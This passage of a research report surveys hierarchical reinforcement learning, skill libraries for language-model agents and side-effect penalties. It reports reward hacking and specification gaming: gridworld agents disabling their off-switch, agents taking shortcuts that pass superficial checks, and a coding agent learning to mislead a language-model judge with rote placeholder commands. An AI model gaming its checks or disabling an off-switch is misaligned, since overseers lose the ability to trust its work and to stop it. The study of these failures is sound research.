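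Skills were unnecessary in the standard point-mass mazes, since agents without them solved every maze once they had trained for long enough. The researchers then built a harder maze, in which the agent starts close to the goal but behind a wall and must first move away from the goal. SOL succeeded about 70 percent of the time, and agents without skills never did.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) extended SOL in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* and investigated where the gains come from. Their method, HBS, lets the controller mix rewards, whereas SOL's controller could pick only one. The five rewards are for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. The controller gives each reward one of three possible weights, which allows $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and chooses how long to pursue the mix, from 1 to 128 steps. A second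 policy then acts to maximise the mixed reward.

After 40 billion steps, HBS had revealed more of the dungeon than SOL or agents without skills. It found Sokoban, a branch reached by going back upstairs, about twice as often as the next best agent. HBS learned more slowly than the others at first and overtook them only after about 5 billion steps, but its skills let it keep improving after the others had levelled off.

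To test whether long-term reasoning explained this, Matthews and colleagues varied the discount factor $\gamma$. An agent largely ignores rewards much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away, which is 100 steps when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 2,000 when it is 0.9995. The agent without skills improved as its discount factor rose to 0.9995, which suggests looking far ahead matters in NetHack. The discount factor of HBS's controller made little difference. Even when it was near 0.99, HBS beat the agent without skills at 0.9995.

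The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from exploration. HBS also generally improved as they added more rewards, whereas SOL got worse. The discount test counts against long-range planning by the controller, but it doesn't rule out long-range planning by the lower-level policy, which kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout and could still account for rewards about 1,000 steps ahead.

The comparison with an agent without skills is also incomplete. Testing every combination of three strengths for the four extra rewards would have taken 81 experiments, so the researchers tested the rewards one at a time and all together. One agent without skills learned to return to earlier levels when given a reward for going upstairs, so some of the apparent benefit of hierarchy may come from having the right extra reward.

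### What an agent loses by committing to a skill

The corridor also shows what skills can cost. Suppose the agent has to stop in cell 18. As with the goal in the middle of a room, no sequence of completed skills will do, because they stop only at every fifth cell. Matthews and colleagues use a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric to express this cost. It concerns regret, the reward an agent misses while learning compared with always following the best policy:

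$$\text{Regret}(M, T) = \text{Regret}(M_\Omega, m) + T\,(V^*_M - V^*_{M_\Omega}).$$

Here $M$ is the original problem and $M_\Omega$ is the same problem when the agent can act only through its skills. The agent has taken $T$ steps and chosen a skill $m$ times, and $V^*$ is the best achievable reward per step. The first term is the reward lost while learning which skills to choose. It is usually smaller than the loss from learning with single actions because the agent makes fewer choices. The second term is the reward lost by having only those skills. If the best policy earns 1 per step and the best use of the skills earns 0.98, this loss is 20 after a thousand steps and 20,000 after a million. Limited skills can therefore increase total reward in a short training run but reduce it in a long one.

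An agent can remove the second term by keeping its single actions, as Wayfarer does, but then it has more choices to learn about. Letting the controller interrupt a skill can also reduce the loss. In the corridor, the agent could then leave the last skill after three cells and stop in cell 18.

Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways in which waiting for a skill to end can hurt. The agent may be unable to react when something unexpected happens, such as a slip that makes another skill a better choice. It may also have learned the wrong preferences among its skills, because it learned them on the assumption that it would have to finish each one. In a small gridworld where every step costs 1, they calculated the expected return for each combination:

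| | Must finish each skill | May switch at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained to finish each skill | −12 | −11 |
| Controller trained to switch at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the first controller switch skills before finishing them saves one step. Retraining it with switching allowed saves three more, so having to finish each skill adds four steps in total. The retrained controller does worst of all if it has to finish its skills, because it relies on being able to switch.

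The main theorem generalizes this ordering. For a controller with a fixed set of skills, the best policy for switching freely does at least as well as the best policy for finishing each skill before switching, even if the second policy is allowed to switch freely when used. The result can fail with more than two levels, because a skill in the middle may pursue a different reward from the level above it.

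Experiments in the four-room gridworld suggest that agents can lose a lot of time by having to finish each skill. With eight learned skills and random slips, agents that had to finish each skill took 28.9 steps on average to reach the goal. The same agents took 23.4 steps when they could switch partway through a skill, and agents trained for switching took 16.8. The gains were usually smaller in simulated robot tasks, where letting robots switch raised success rates by two or three percentage points on three tasks and by 23 points on a fourth.

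Committing to a skill still helped during training. Agents that could switch skills at every step from the start learned less well, presumably because they rarely followed one long enough to reach anywhere new. Liu and Jing therefore recommend that an agent finish each skill while gathering experience and switch freely once it has learned.

This advice may not suit focused skills. Their penalty typically applies to the state in which a skill ends, so an interruption that improves performance could weaken the protection against side effects. In MudWorld, if a controller interrupted the treasure skill after the mud but before the puddle, the agent would still be muddy and could make a mess that the complete skill avoids.

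### Skill libraries for language models

Language-model agents can also learn skills, but they store them as text or code. Code runs for several steps like any other skill, while text is advice that the model may or may not follow.

*SKILLRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents skills as text. The agent is a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3, turns records of successful and failed attempts into short lessons, each with a note on when it applies. One lesson for fetching two objects is to secure the first before looking for the second. The agent learns from demonstrations how to use the lessons and then trains by reinforcement learning. Whenever it does badly on some type of task, o3 adds to the library, which grew from 55 skills to 100.

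The agent completed 89.9 percent of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and 72.7 percent of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The same model trained without skills, using the same reinforcement learning method, GRPO, completed 77.6 and 66.1 percent. Xia and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that the 12-point gain on ALFWorld comes directly from the skills. When they left out the demonstrations but kept the skills, success fell to 65.2 percent, well below the agent without skills. The agent without skills had received neither demonstrations nor lessons from o3, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a skill library from the benefit of a strong teacher.

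In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to write its own skills as code. Their method, SAGE (Skill Augmented GRPO for self-Evolution), uses pairs of similar tasks in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. The agent can use skills from the first task in the second. If it completes both tasks and uses one of those skills in the second, it earns a bonus of 1 on each task. This encourages it to write reusable code.

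The researchers also tested the trained agent with an empty library, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the stored skills from that of the training:

| | Tasks completed | Groups of three similar tasks all completed | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without skills | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| SAGE, empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
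| SAGE, with its library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

The library barely changed how many tasks the agent completed, but it made the agent more consistent across similar tasks and cut the number of steps by about a quarter. The agent also wrote less text, but most of that reduction occurred even with an empty library. SAGE began with demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the researchers report that it still beat an agent without skills that had also received demonstrations.

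### Whether libraries hold transferable skill

The tasks in AppWorld come in groups of three with nearly the same instructions, so reusing code there is easy. Several benchmarks from 2026 make reuse harder. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 tasks in each of five domains, ordered by difficulty and with opportunities to reuse earlier work. Agents generally did better when they worked through the tasks in sequence. But across two models and three domains, agents that only kept their earlier work and feedback in context did nearly as well on average as agents that also maintained a skill library. An earlier version of the paper reports that explicit skills helped on tasks that need a repeatable procedure or a precise output, and that weaker models tended to build larger libraries of narrow, fragmented skills.

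*SkillLearnBench* (2026) likewise found that learned skills help most on tasks with a clear workflow to reuse, and can hurt on open-ended tasks. Repeated revision improved skills mainly when the feedback came from outside the agent. Agents that revised their skills using only their own feedback did not keep improving.

The most detailed test is by Lei, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolBench*. They built 30 families of related tasks, covering work such as debugging, data processing and scheduling. An agent learns from three tasks in each family and may write or revise skills as it goes. The researchers then freeze its library and give it three harder tasks. One hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, one contains a tempting shortcut, and one requires several skills together. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The averages on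 the harder tasks were close together:

| What the agent could consult | Success on the harder tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier tasks | 34.7% |
| Human-written skills, never revised | 32.2% |
| Human-written skills, revised after every learning task | 35.5% |
| Its own skills, revised only after failures | 32.1% |
| Its own skills, revised after every learning task | 35.1% |
| Summaries of its earlier attempts, with no skills | 37.6% |

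No kind of skill library gave a clear advantage over having no skills. Each model faced 90 of these tasks, so differences of about a point mean little. Summaries of what the agent had done helped more than the skills it drew from them. Skills did often help when agents repeated the tasks they had learned from. Lei and colleagues conclude that agents adapt to particular tasks but rarely form robust, reusable skills, and that turning experience into a skill discards details they need later. Forcing agents to save more supporting files did not reliably help.

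This seems to contradict SkillRL, in which replacing the skills with raw records cut success by more than 20 points. Differences in the models and tasks may explain the different results. SkillRL trained a small model to use short lessons on familiar types of task. The models in SkillEvolBench were much stronger and had no such training, so they may have been better at finding the useful parts of a longer record.

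### Established gains and unmeasured hacking

The best-supported gain is wider exploration in games where useful rewards are far apart. Wayfarer, SOL and HBS all explored more widely than agents without skills, although only Wayfarer and the DIAYN version of SOL discovered their skills. Language-model agents can save steps by reusing code on very similar tasks, but there is little evidence yet that their libraries help with new kinds of task. None of these systems used focused skills, so their results are weak evidence about whether skills that avoid side effects would do as well outside small gridworlds.

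The main experiments also don't track a proxy return alongside a true one, so they can't show whether the stronger agents hacked their rewards more or less. SOL's NetHack result is a higher game score, which an agent can raise indefinitely by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters. Matthews and colleagues avoided that exploit by rewarding HBS for revealing the map, which is finite, and exploring it leads the agent deeper. That reward is a better proxy, but using it doesn't test whether skills make hacking less likely. SAGE's bonus for reusing code is also a proxy, since an agent could earn it by calling a function that contributes nothing. The SAGE researchers counted how often agents used skills and succeeded, but those counts don't show whether the skills were needed.

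SkillEvolBench comes closest because some of its tasks contain a shortcut. Taking it can pass a superficial check, but hidden tests and a review of the agent's work are meant to catch it. The ten models succeeded on 43.7 percent of these tasks without skills, and on 38.3 percent with skills they had written themselves and revised only after failures. On the other two kinds of harder task, the same skills lowered success by only about one percentage point. Following a stored procedure may make an agent less alert to shortcuts it should avoid, but the success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that took the shortcut from one that tried honestly and failed.

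## Whether the skills or the side-effect penalty prevents the hacking

Since 2018, researchers have added side-effect penalties directly to the task reward of agents that choose one primitive action at a time. Focused skills may be just another way to apply such a penalty, in which case an agent without skills could learn to leave plants alone equally well.

### Three penalties for agents without skills

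Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, described a pattern that most of these penalties fit. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is a baseline state, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The deviation measure $d$ gives the size of the difference between the actual state and the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that difference.

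Suppose a robot can stand in ten places in a room that also contains a vase. The quickest route to its goal knocks the vase over, and a detour leaves it intact. Together, the robot's position and the vase's condition give 20 possible states, ten with the vase intact and ten with it broken. If the robot does nothing, the vase stays intact.

Relative reachability, from the same paper, penalises the robot for losing access to states:

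$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(s'; y) - R(s; y)\}.$$

Here $s$ is the present state, and the sum runs over all $n$ states $y$ of the environment. Without discounting or chance events, $R(x; y)$ is 1 if the robot can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it can't. From the baseline, the robot can reach all 20 states. After breaking the vase it can reach only ten, so the penalty is 0.5, while taking the detour incurs no penalty. With two vases there would be 40 states, and the penalty would be 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. A simpler measure, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty whether the agent breaks one vase or both, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the other.

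Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$, which stand for other goals the agent might have. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the highest return the agent could still earn on $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent then learns from

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

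Suppose one auxiliary reward is for standing beside an intact vase and another is for standing at the window, and each is worth 0.9 if the robot waits. Breaking the vase reduces the first to zero and leaves the second about the same. The change divided by the total value of waiting is $0.9/1.8 = 0.5$, so with the paper's default $\lambda$ of 0.67 the robot loses about 0.34 in reward.

This penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it would also penalize the robot for mending a broken vase. Turner and colleagues chose it because a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch, since staying switched on takes away none of the agent's options. In their tests, agents penalized only for losses did disable the switch.

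The future-tasks method, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent earns a bonus for remaining able to do so:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that task's goal from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before then. Suppose each of the room's 20 states is equally likely to be the future goal and $\gamma$ is close to 1. The robot finishes with a bonus of nearly $\beta$ if the vase is intact and about $\beta/2$ if it is broken.

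These methods worked in small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues rewarded their agents for completing a task and recorded a hidden penalty for a side effect. The true reward in ForageWorld is similar because it counts plants that the proxy ignores. An ordinary agent pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off-switch. The full version of their method avoided the side effects in all five test worlds, though it planned with a perfect model of each world. As few as five randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects.

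The future-tasks agent caused no side effects in the three worlds where Krakovna and colleagues could calculate the bonus exactly. In a harder puzzle with three boxes, where they had to estimate the bonus with a neural network, the agent averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the bonus. An agent can therefore avoid harms that the reward omits without learning skills, at least in worlds this small.

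### How a baseline can mislead the agent

The choice of baseline can create new problems:

| Baseline | What it compares the present with | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | The agent takes sushi away from a diner |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase, then lets it break |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | The agent leaves a door open and the wind breaks a vase |

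In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carried a dish to a person who would eat it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent using the starting-state baseline could reduce its penalty by moving the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

The inaction baseline removes that incentive, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it fails when the task is to prevent something. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, it counted as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stayed intact, so the agent put it back on the belt after collecting the reward.

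The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for each change only once, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back. But it can also remove the agent's reason to prevent damage. Suppose the agent must open its front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. A penalty that counts future effects penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and closing the door does not reduce the penalty.

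Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to a baseline that runs from the start of the episode. They proved that with this baseline, their bonus gives the agent no incentive to interfere in a deterministic environment. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, still considered the wider problem unsolved. A good baseline would encourage the agent to close the door but not to put the vase back, and this requires knowing which changes are the purpose of the task.

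They also point out that doing nothing can be dangerous, such as when the agent is driving on a motorway. The more precisely an agent can predict consequences, the more differences it finds between acting and not acting. A strong penalty may then stop it from acting at all, while a weak one may fail to prevent real harm.

Focused skills use a starting-state baseline that resets with each skill. In the gridworlds of Colaço Carr and colleagues, nothing changed unless the agent moved, so the sushi problem could not arise. In a kitchen with people in it, a skill could lose reward because someone else ate or moved something, and could learn to stop them. The target variables help with the vase on the belt, because a skill that targets the vase is not penalized for changing it and has no reason to put it back. But each training episode ends when the skill does, so the penalty would not count a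 vase that broke a minute later.

### Harmful and helpful changes

A penalty on change also needs some way to tell harmful changes from helpful ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. Whatever the penalty's weight, the controller may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste.

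Tong, Lu and colleagues tested a similar problem in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), using gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. Their agent had no skills and earned a task reward only for reaching a goal quickly. In a world where nobody needed rescuing, a penalty based on attainable utility raised the share of vats left intact from 4 percent to over 99 percent. In a similar world with a person trapped in the vat, the same penalty cut the rescue rate from 99 percent to 0.3 percent. Without the penalty, the agent had saved the person only because the vat was in its way. Adding a reward for the trapped person's welfare brought the rescue rate back above 99 percent.

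The future-tasks and attainable-utility methods have a related limitation. They protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, so harm to someone else counts only if it also affects what the agent could do later. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary rewards with scores from several evaluators and raises the penalty weight after each observed harm.

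### Penalising skill learning or the task

A penalty applied during skill learning doesn't have to be applied again for each task. The agent can reuse the resulting skills on many tasks, and the designer can leave each task reward as it is. A penalty applied during the task changes the agent's objective, so the designer has to choose a weight that suits the task reward. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn auxiliary reward. When the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1, the penalty for this loss outweighed the reward of 1 for success, and the agent never went to the goal.

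The penalty for focused skills also takes less computation, because it only compares two lists of variables. Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, and the exact future-tasks calculation ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. However, the reduction in computation comes from the list, and an agent without skills could use the same list during its task.

Side-effect penalties can also reuse what an agent has already learned. Turner and colleagues suggest training an agent to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then reusing what it learned about the value of each state as auxiliary rewards for a more ambitious task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning policies that reach distinct states, much as VIC does, to make relative reachability practical in larger worlds. Skill discovery would then help to compute the penalty.

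A penalty applied during the task can still let an agent cause the side effects that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If the penalty for breaking something is 0.5, an agent won't break a vase for a reward of 0.1, but it will break eggs to make an omelette for a reward of 5. An agent that can act only through skills that never break eggs cannot make the omelette, however large the reward.

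The same flexibility makes the agent vulnerable to reward hacking. If a flawed reward gives 5 for a damaging exploit, that reward outweighs the penalty just as the reward for the omelette does. If the penalty was instead applied while the skills were being learned, no later task reward can outweigh it, provided the controller can act only through those skills.

A penalty that restarts with every skill can miss damage that builds up. If ten skills each leave two muddy cells, each one seems to do little damage, but together they leave 20. A penalty measured from the start of the task can count the total.

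Both approaches need something besides a penalty to motivate the agent. In *RLVP* (2026), training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run, because the agent could avoid the penalty without doing anything useful. The reward for focused skills includes a term for controlling the target variable, which should reduce this risk.

Work on robots uses both approaches. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) applies a safety constraint while a robot discovers skills in the real world, using a user-supplied cost function and a hand-defined set of safe states. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) instead learns from demonstrations how risky each skill is in each state, and uses these predictions to choose skills during the task. *SAFER* (2022) argues that learning skills from past data isn't enough, and that a method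 must also model the safety of the later task.

### The missing agent without skills

Colaço Carr and colleagues cite attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method, but they compare their agents with neither. They also include no agent without skills, with or without a penalty. This table shows which combinations they tested on a proxy reward:

| What the agent chooses between | Penalty during skill learning | Penalty during the task | Tested |
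|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves | not applicable | no | no |
| Single moves | not applicable | yes | no |
| Ordinary skills | no | no | yes |
| Ordinary skills | no | yes | no |
| Skills with one target each | no | no | no |
| Focused skills | yes | no | yes |

They also tested DUSDi skills, which have one target each and a penalty that allows shared damage. Those agents hacked the proxy, so giving each skill its own target is evidently not enough. The MudWorld test without a penalty supports this conclusion, although it measured task success and didn't compare proxy and true returns. Among agents with skills, the side-effect penalty appears to provide most of the protection. Whether skills add any protection of their own remains untested.

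Indirect evidence suggests that the timing of the penalty matters. DUSDi agents did worse than focused ones even when they trained on the true reward, which is the best guide a controller could have during a task, so adding a penalty at that stage probably would not have helped them much. If an agent is restricted to its skills, the penalty has to come early enough to shape them. This constraint does not apply to an agent that chooses single moves.

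The most informative experiment would compare an agent that uses focused skills with one that chooses single moves and receives the same penalty during the task. Both agents should have the same state variables, and the single-move agent should not be penalized for changing any variable that a focused skill may target. The experiment should count the steps spent on skill discovery as part of training, and include several tasks in the same world to measure the benefit of reuse. It should also report both returns, because an agent that never leaves its starting cell does no damage.

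If the single-move agent matched the focused one on both returns, the skills would add nothing in that world. If it avoided damage but rarely finished the task, the penalty would explain the safety and the skills would explain the capability. That seems likely in ForageWorld, where an agent must collect four units and reach the far corner within 60 steps to earn anything. If the single-move agent learned the task but accepted damage to get more proxy reward, the skills would have a safety benefit of their own.

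### Where knowledge of the true reward enters

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses language models that learn from an automatic checker, which sometimes accepts wrong answers. A common penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself. It limits how far the model changes but not in which direction, because it doesn't depend on which answers are correct. A side-effect penalty has the same limitation if it is the same whatever the designer wants to protect. Random auxiliary rewards worked for Turner and colleagues because the damage in their worlds also restricted what the agent could do later. In the world with the trapped person, a similar penalty discouraged the change that mattered most.

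For focused skills, this knowledge comes mainly from the list of state variables and the choice of targets. In ForageWorld, plants are on the list but are never targets. Together, these choices specify that the agent should leave the plants intact, a requirement the proxy reward omits.

The weights do little to match the penalty to the harm. The penalty scales each change by the variable's range, so a resource skill that ends as far as possible from its starting point incurs the same penalty as one that destroys a plant, even though the two changes aren't equally bad under the true reward. The formula also adds less penalty for each additional plant destroyed. Destroying one plant incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, but destroying all three incurs only $\sqrt{3}\,\lambda$, or about $1.73\lambda$.

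Researchers can also add knowledge when they tune the penalty. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. For the future-tasks method, they used the largest weight that still let the agent do its task, a choice that requires only the task reward. Tuning the focused penalty in FourRooms added no knowledge about plants or mud.

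A designer who can list the plants and exclude them from the targets could also change the task reward to penalize trampling them. For a single task, that may be simpler than training a set of skills. Focused skills become more useful when there are many tasks, because the designer makes these choices once and doesn't have to decide how large the penalty should be for each new reward.

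## Reward hacking inside agents that learn skills

An agent that learns skills has several rewards it could exploit. The controller learns from the task reward, and each skill has its own training reward. Some language-model agents earn a bonus for using skills, or are allowed to keep any skill that passes a test. Each of these rewards and tests is a proxy for something the designer wants.

A poor result doesn't prove that an agent has hacked its reward. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) count a coding agent's program as a confirmed hack only if it contains a known trick for defeating the tests, passes the tests that the trick can defeat, and fails a stricter check that the trick can't defeat. A skill that merely stops helping on new tasks doesn't meet this standard. It generalises poorly, a problem that *Do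 Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) studies by testing skills on unseen tasks of the type they were learned from.

### Skills that differ only trivially

VIC and DIAYN reward a skill when a discriminator can identify which skill ran. With $N$ equally likely skills, the reward can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits.

Suppose an agent learns two skills in a corridor of 100 cells. If one skill always ends in cell 1 and the other in cell 2, the discriminator can learn to tell them apart every time, and both skills earn the maximum reward of 1 bit. They would earn no more by ending in cells 1 and 100, so the agent has no reason to walk further.

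In one documented case, designers wanted a four-legged robot to learn varied movement, but it met the objective by striking poses on the spot. This is specification gaming, though not reward hacking in the narrower sense, because a pose is useless and does no harm. A loophole in a skill reward can also permit real damage. For example, DUSDi's penalty is zero if every skill knocks over the same cup.

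The same reward also discourages agents from exploring new places. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning More Skills Through Optimistic Exploration*, traced this to the discriminator, which learns only from places the agent has already visited. With 16 skills, the agent receives a reward of 4 bits in a familiar place where the discriminator is certain and right. In a new place, the discriminator might assign each skill a probability of 1/16, which makes the reward zero. The agent then receives 4 bits less for exploring, even if the discriminator could learn to recognise the skill there perfectly with more training. If the discriminator confidently guesses the wrong skill, the reward falls below zero.

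Their remedy, called DISDAIN, trains several discriminators and pays the agent a bonus where they disagree. The bonus is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 1 bit for an even choice between two skills. With two discriminators and two skills, A and B, the bonus works like this:

| Predictions in a given state | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Bonus |
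|---|---|---|---|
| Both are certain of A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is certain of A, the other of B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both give A and B equal odds | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the middle row, the discriminators disagree because they lack data, so the agent should go there again. In the last row, they agree that the two skills really overlap, so another visit would teach them little. Strouse and colleagues found that the bonus helped agents learn more skills in a four-room gridworld and across 57 Atari games, and that it worked better than general-purpose exploration bonuses.

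The timidity that DISDAIN corrects is poor performance caused by a badly designed reward, not exploitation by the agent. The bonus also doesn't fix the first problem, because it vanishes once the discriminators agree, and the agent then earns as much for reaching neighbouring cells as distant ones.

### Skills that are optimal for the wrong subgoal

A skill can also learn to achieve its own subgoal perfectly and still hurt performance on the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) defines two kinds of optimal policy for a task that the designer has divided into subtasks. A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it earns the highest return of all the policies that the division allows. It is *recursively optimal* if each skill does as well as possible on its own subgoal, given the skills it calls on.

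This gridworld shows the difference. The agent starts at S and must reach G. A wall (#) separates two rooms, with a door (D) at the top and another at the bottom. A delicate plant (P) is just beyond the lower door.

```
      1  2  3  4  5  6  7
  1   .  .  .  D  .  .  G
  2   .  .  .  #  .  .  .
  3   .  .  .  #  .  .  .
  4   .  .  S  #  .  .  .
  5   .  .  .  D  P  .  .
```

The agent loses 1 point for each step and 10 for trampling the plant. It has two skills. The first takes it out of the left-hand room by the quickest route and ends at either door. The second starts at a door, works only in the right-hand room and takes the agent to the goal.

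| Route | Steps in first skill | Steps in second skill | Plants trampled | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower door | 2 | 7 | 1 | −19 |
| Upper door | 4 | 3 | 0 | −7 |

The first skill is penalized only for its own steps, so it learns to use the lower door. The second skill then can't get around the plant. This policy is recursively optimal, and more training won't improve it. The hierarchically optimal policy uses the upper door.

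The task reward here is correct because it includes the plant, but the first skill's reward is a proxy that ignores everything after the door. By taking the lower door, the skill gains 2 units of its own reward and lowers the task return by 12. This fits this report's definition of reward hacking at the level of the skill, although the controller has exploited nothing.

Dietterich let the designer attach an extra reward or penalty, called a pseudo-reward, to the states where a skill can end. In this map, any penalty above 2 for the lower door would send the agent to the upper one. But the right penalty depends on what comes next, and another task might need the lower door. Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it lets an agent learn a skill without knowing which task it will serve, and reuse it in many. For the same reason, when learning the skill, the agent ignores how the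 skill's final state affects the rest of the task.

The side-effect penalty in focused VIC also depends on the state in which a skill ends, so it works like a pseudo-reward that suits many tasks. The penalty would not have helped the first skill in this map, which stops at the door with the plant intact. A large enough penalty would stop the second skill from trampling the plant, but the agent would then be stuck at the lower door. It would be better to give the agent a separate skill for each door, as Sutton and colleagues did on their four-room map, so the controller can choose between them.

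### Skills that disappear during training

If separate skill rewards cause these problems, an obvious alternative is to train every skill on the task reward. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2017) did this in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, which learns both what each skill does and when it stops. The rule for stopping depends on the advantage of continuing with skill $\omega$ in state $s$:

$$A(s, \omega) = Q(s, \omega) - V(s).$$

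$Q(s,\omega)$ is the expected return if the agent continues the skill, and $V(s)$ is the expected return if the controller chooses again. Training makes the skill more likely to stop where $A$ is negative and less likely to stop where it is positive.

If the controller always chooses the best skill, $V$ equals the highest $Q$ among the skills, so $A$ is never positive. Suppose the current skill has an estimated value of 4.9 and another has 5.0. The advantage is −0.1, so training makes the current skill more likely to stop. Estimates fluctuate during learning, so another skill often looks slightly better, and nothing in training makes a skill less likely to stop. Skills therefore tend to shrink until each lasts a single step.

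Bacon and colleagues countered this by adding a small constant to the advantage, which in effect penalizes the agent for switching. With a constant of 0.2, the skill in the example would continue, because −0.1 + 0.2 is positive. If the constant is too large, however, the first skill the agent chooses may run for the whole episode. Even without this penalty, one skill can take over if its policy can solve the whole task. The controller chooses it more often, so it gets more practice and the others fall further behind.

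Neither kind of collapse is reward hacking, since the agent may still do the task as well as the designer hoped. It loses the reusable skills, which were never part of the task reward. This may help explain why SOL, the NetHack method, gained nothing from its hierarchy when every level learned from the task reward alone. Collapse into single steps could also matter for safety, because the controller regains the fine control that longer skills would have taken away.

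### Rewards for process and skill use

A designer can reward a language-model agent for using skills, but this creates another proxy. SAGE, Wang and colleagues' method for training an agent to write its own code, gives a bonus for reusing that code. The agent gets the bonus only if it completes its tasks, but the function it calls doesn't have to be useful.

There is no evidence that SAGE's agent did this. It completed 72.0 percent of tasks with the bonus and 69.8 percent when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the outcome, so the bonus did not reduce success. Their results show that frequent use is a poor measure of usefulness. Before training, the model used skills often and wrote more of them than the trained agent, but it succeeded less often when it used them. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of 124 papers, Li (2026) draws the same conclusion from a benchmark in which high rates of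 skill use did not guarantee any benefit. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for a related failure in agents that do research with search tools.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, document a clear exploit of a reward for process. Their agent first writes a plan for a software task and then works through it in stages. It earns a reward for the final result and another for each stage that meets its goal. Computer code checks some of these goals, and a language model judges the rest. Each step in a stage receives one of four rewards:

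| | Stage meets its goal | Stage doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent solves the task | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Agent fails the task | −0.8 | −1.2 |

The method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones. It uses the stage rewards only when every attempt fails or at least three-quarters succeed. If every attempt fails, each gets the same −1 for the final result, so only the verdicts on the stages distinguish them. When the agent can't yet solve a task, it can therefore improve its reward only by passing the stage checks, including the judge's.

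The full method also penalises individual commands that match a list of empty behaviours, such as running the same command several times in a row. When the researchers removed this penalty and trained for 30 steps, the agent learned to mislead the judge with rote actions such as printing text, rereading files and running placeholder commands. Repeated commands rose 66.8 percent above the untrained model's level. The agent still improved at the real task, solving 49.4 percent of the test problems compared with 44.0 percent for the untrained model, but an agent trained with the penalty solved 56.0 percent.

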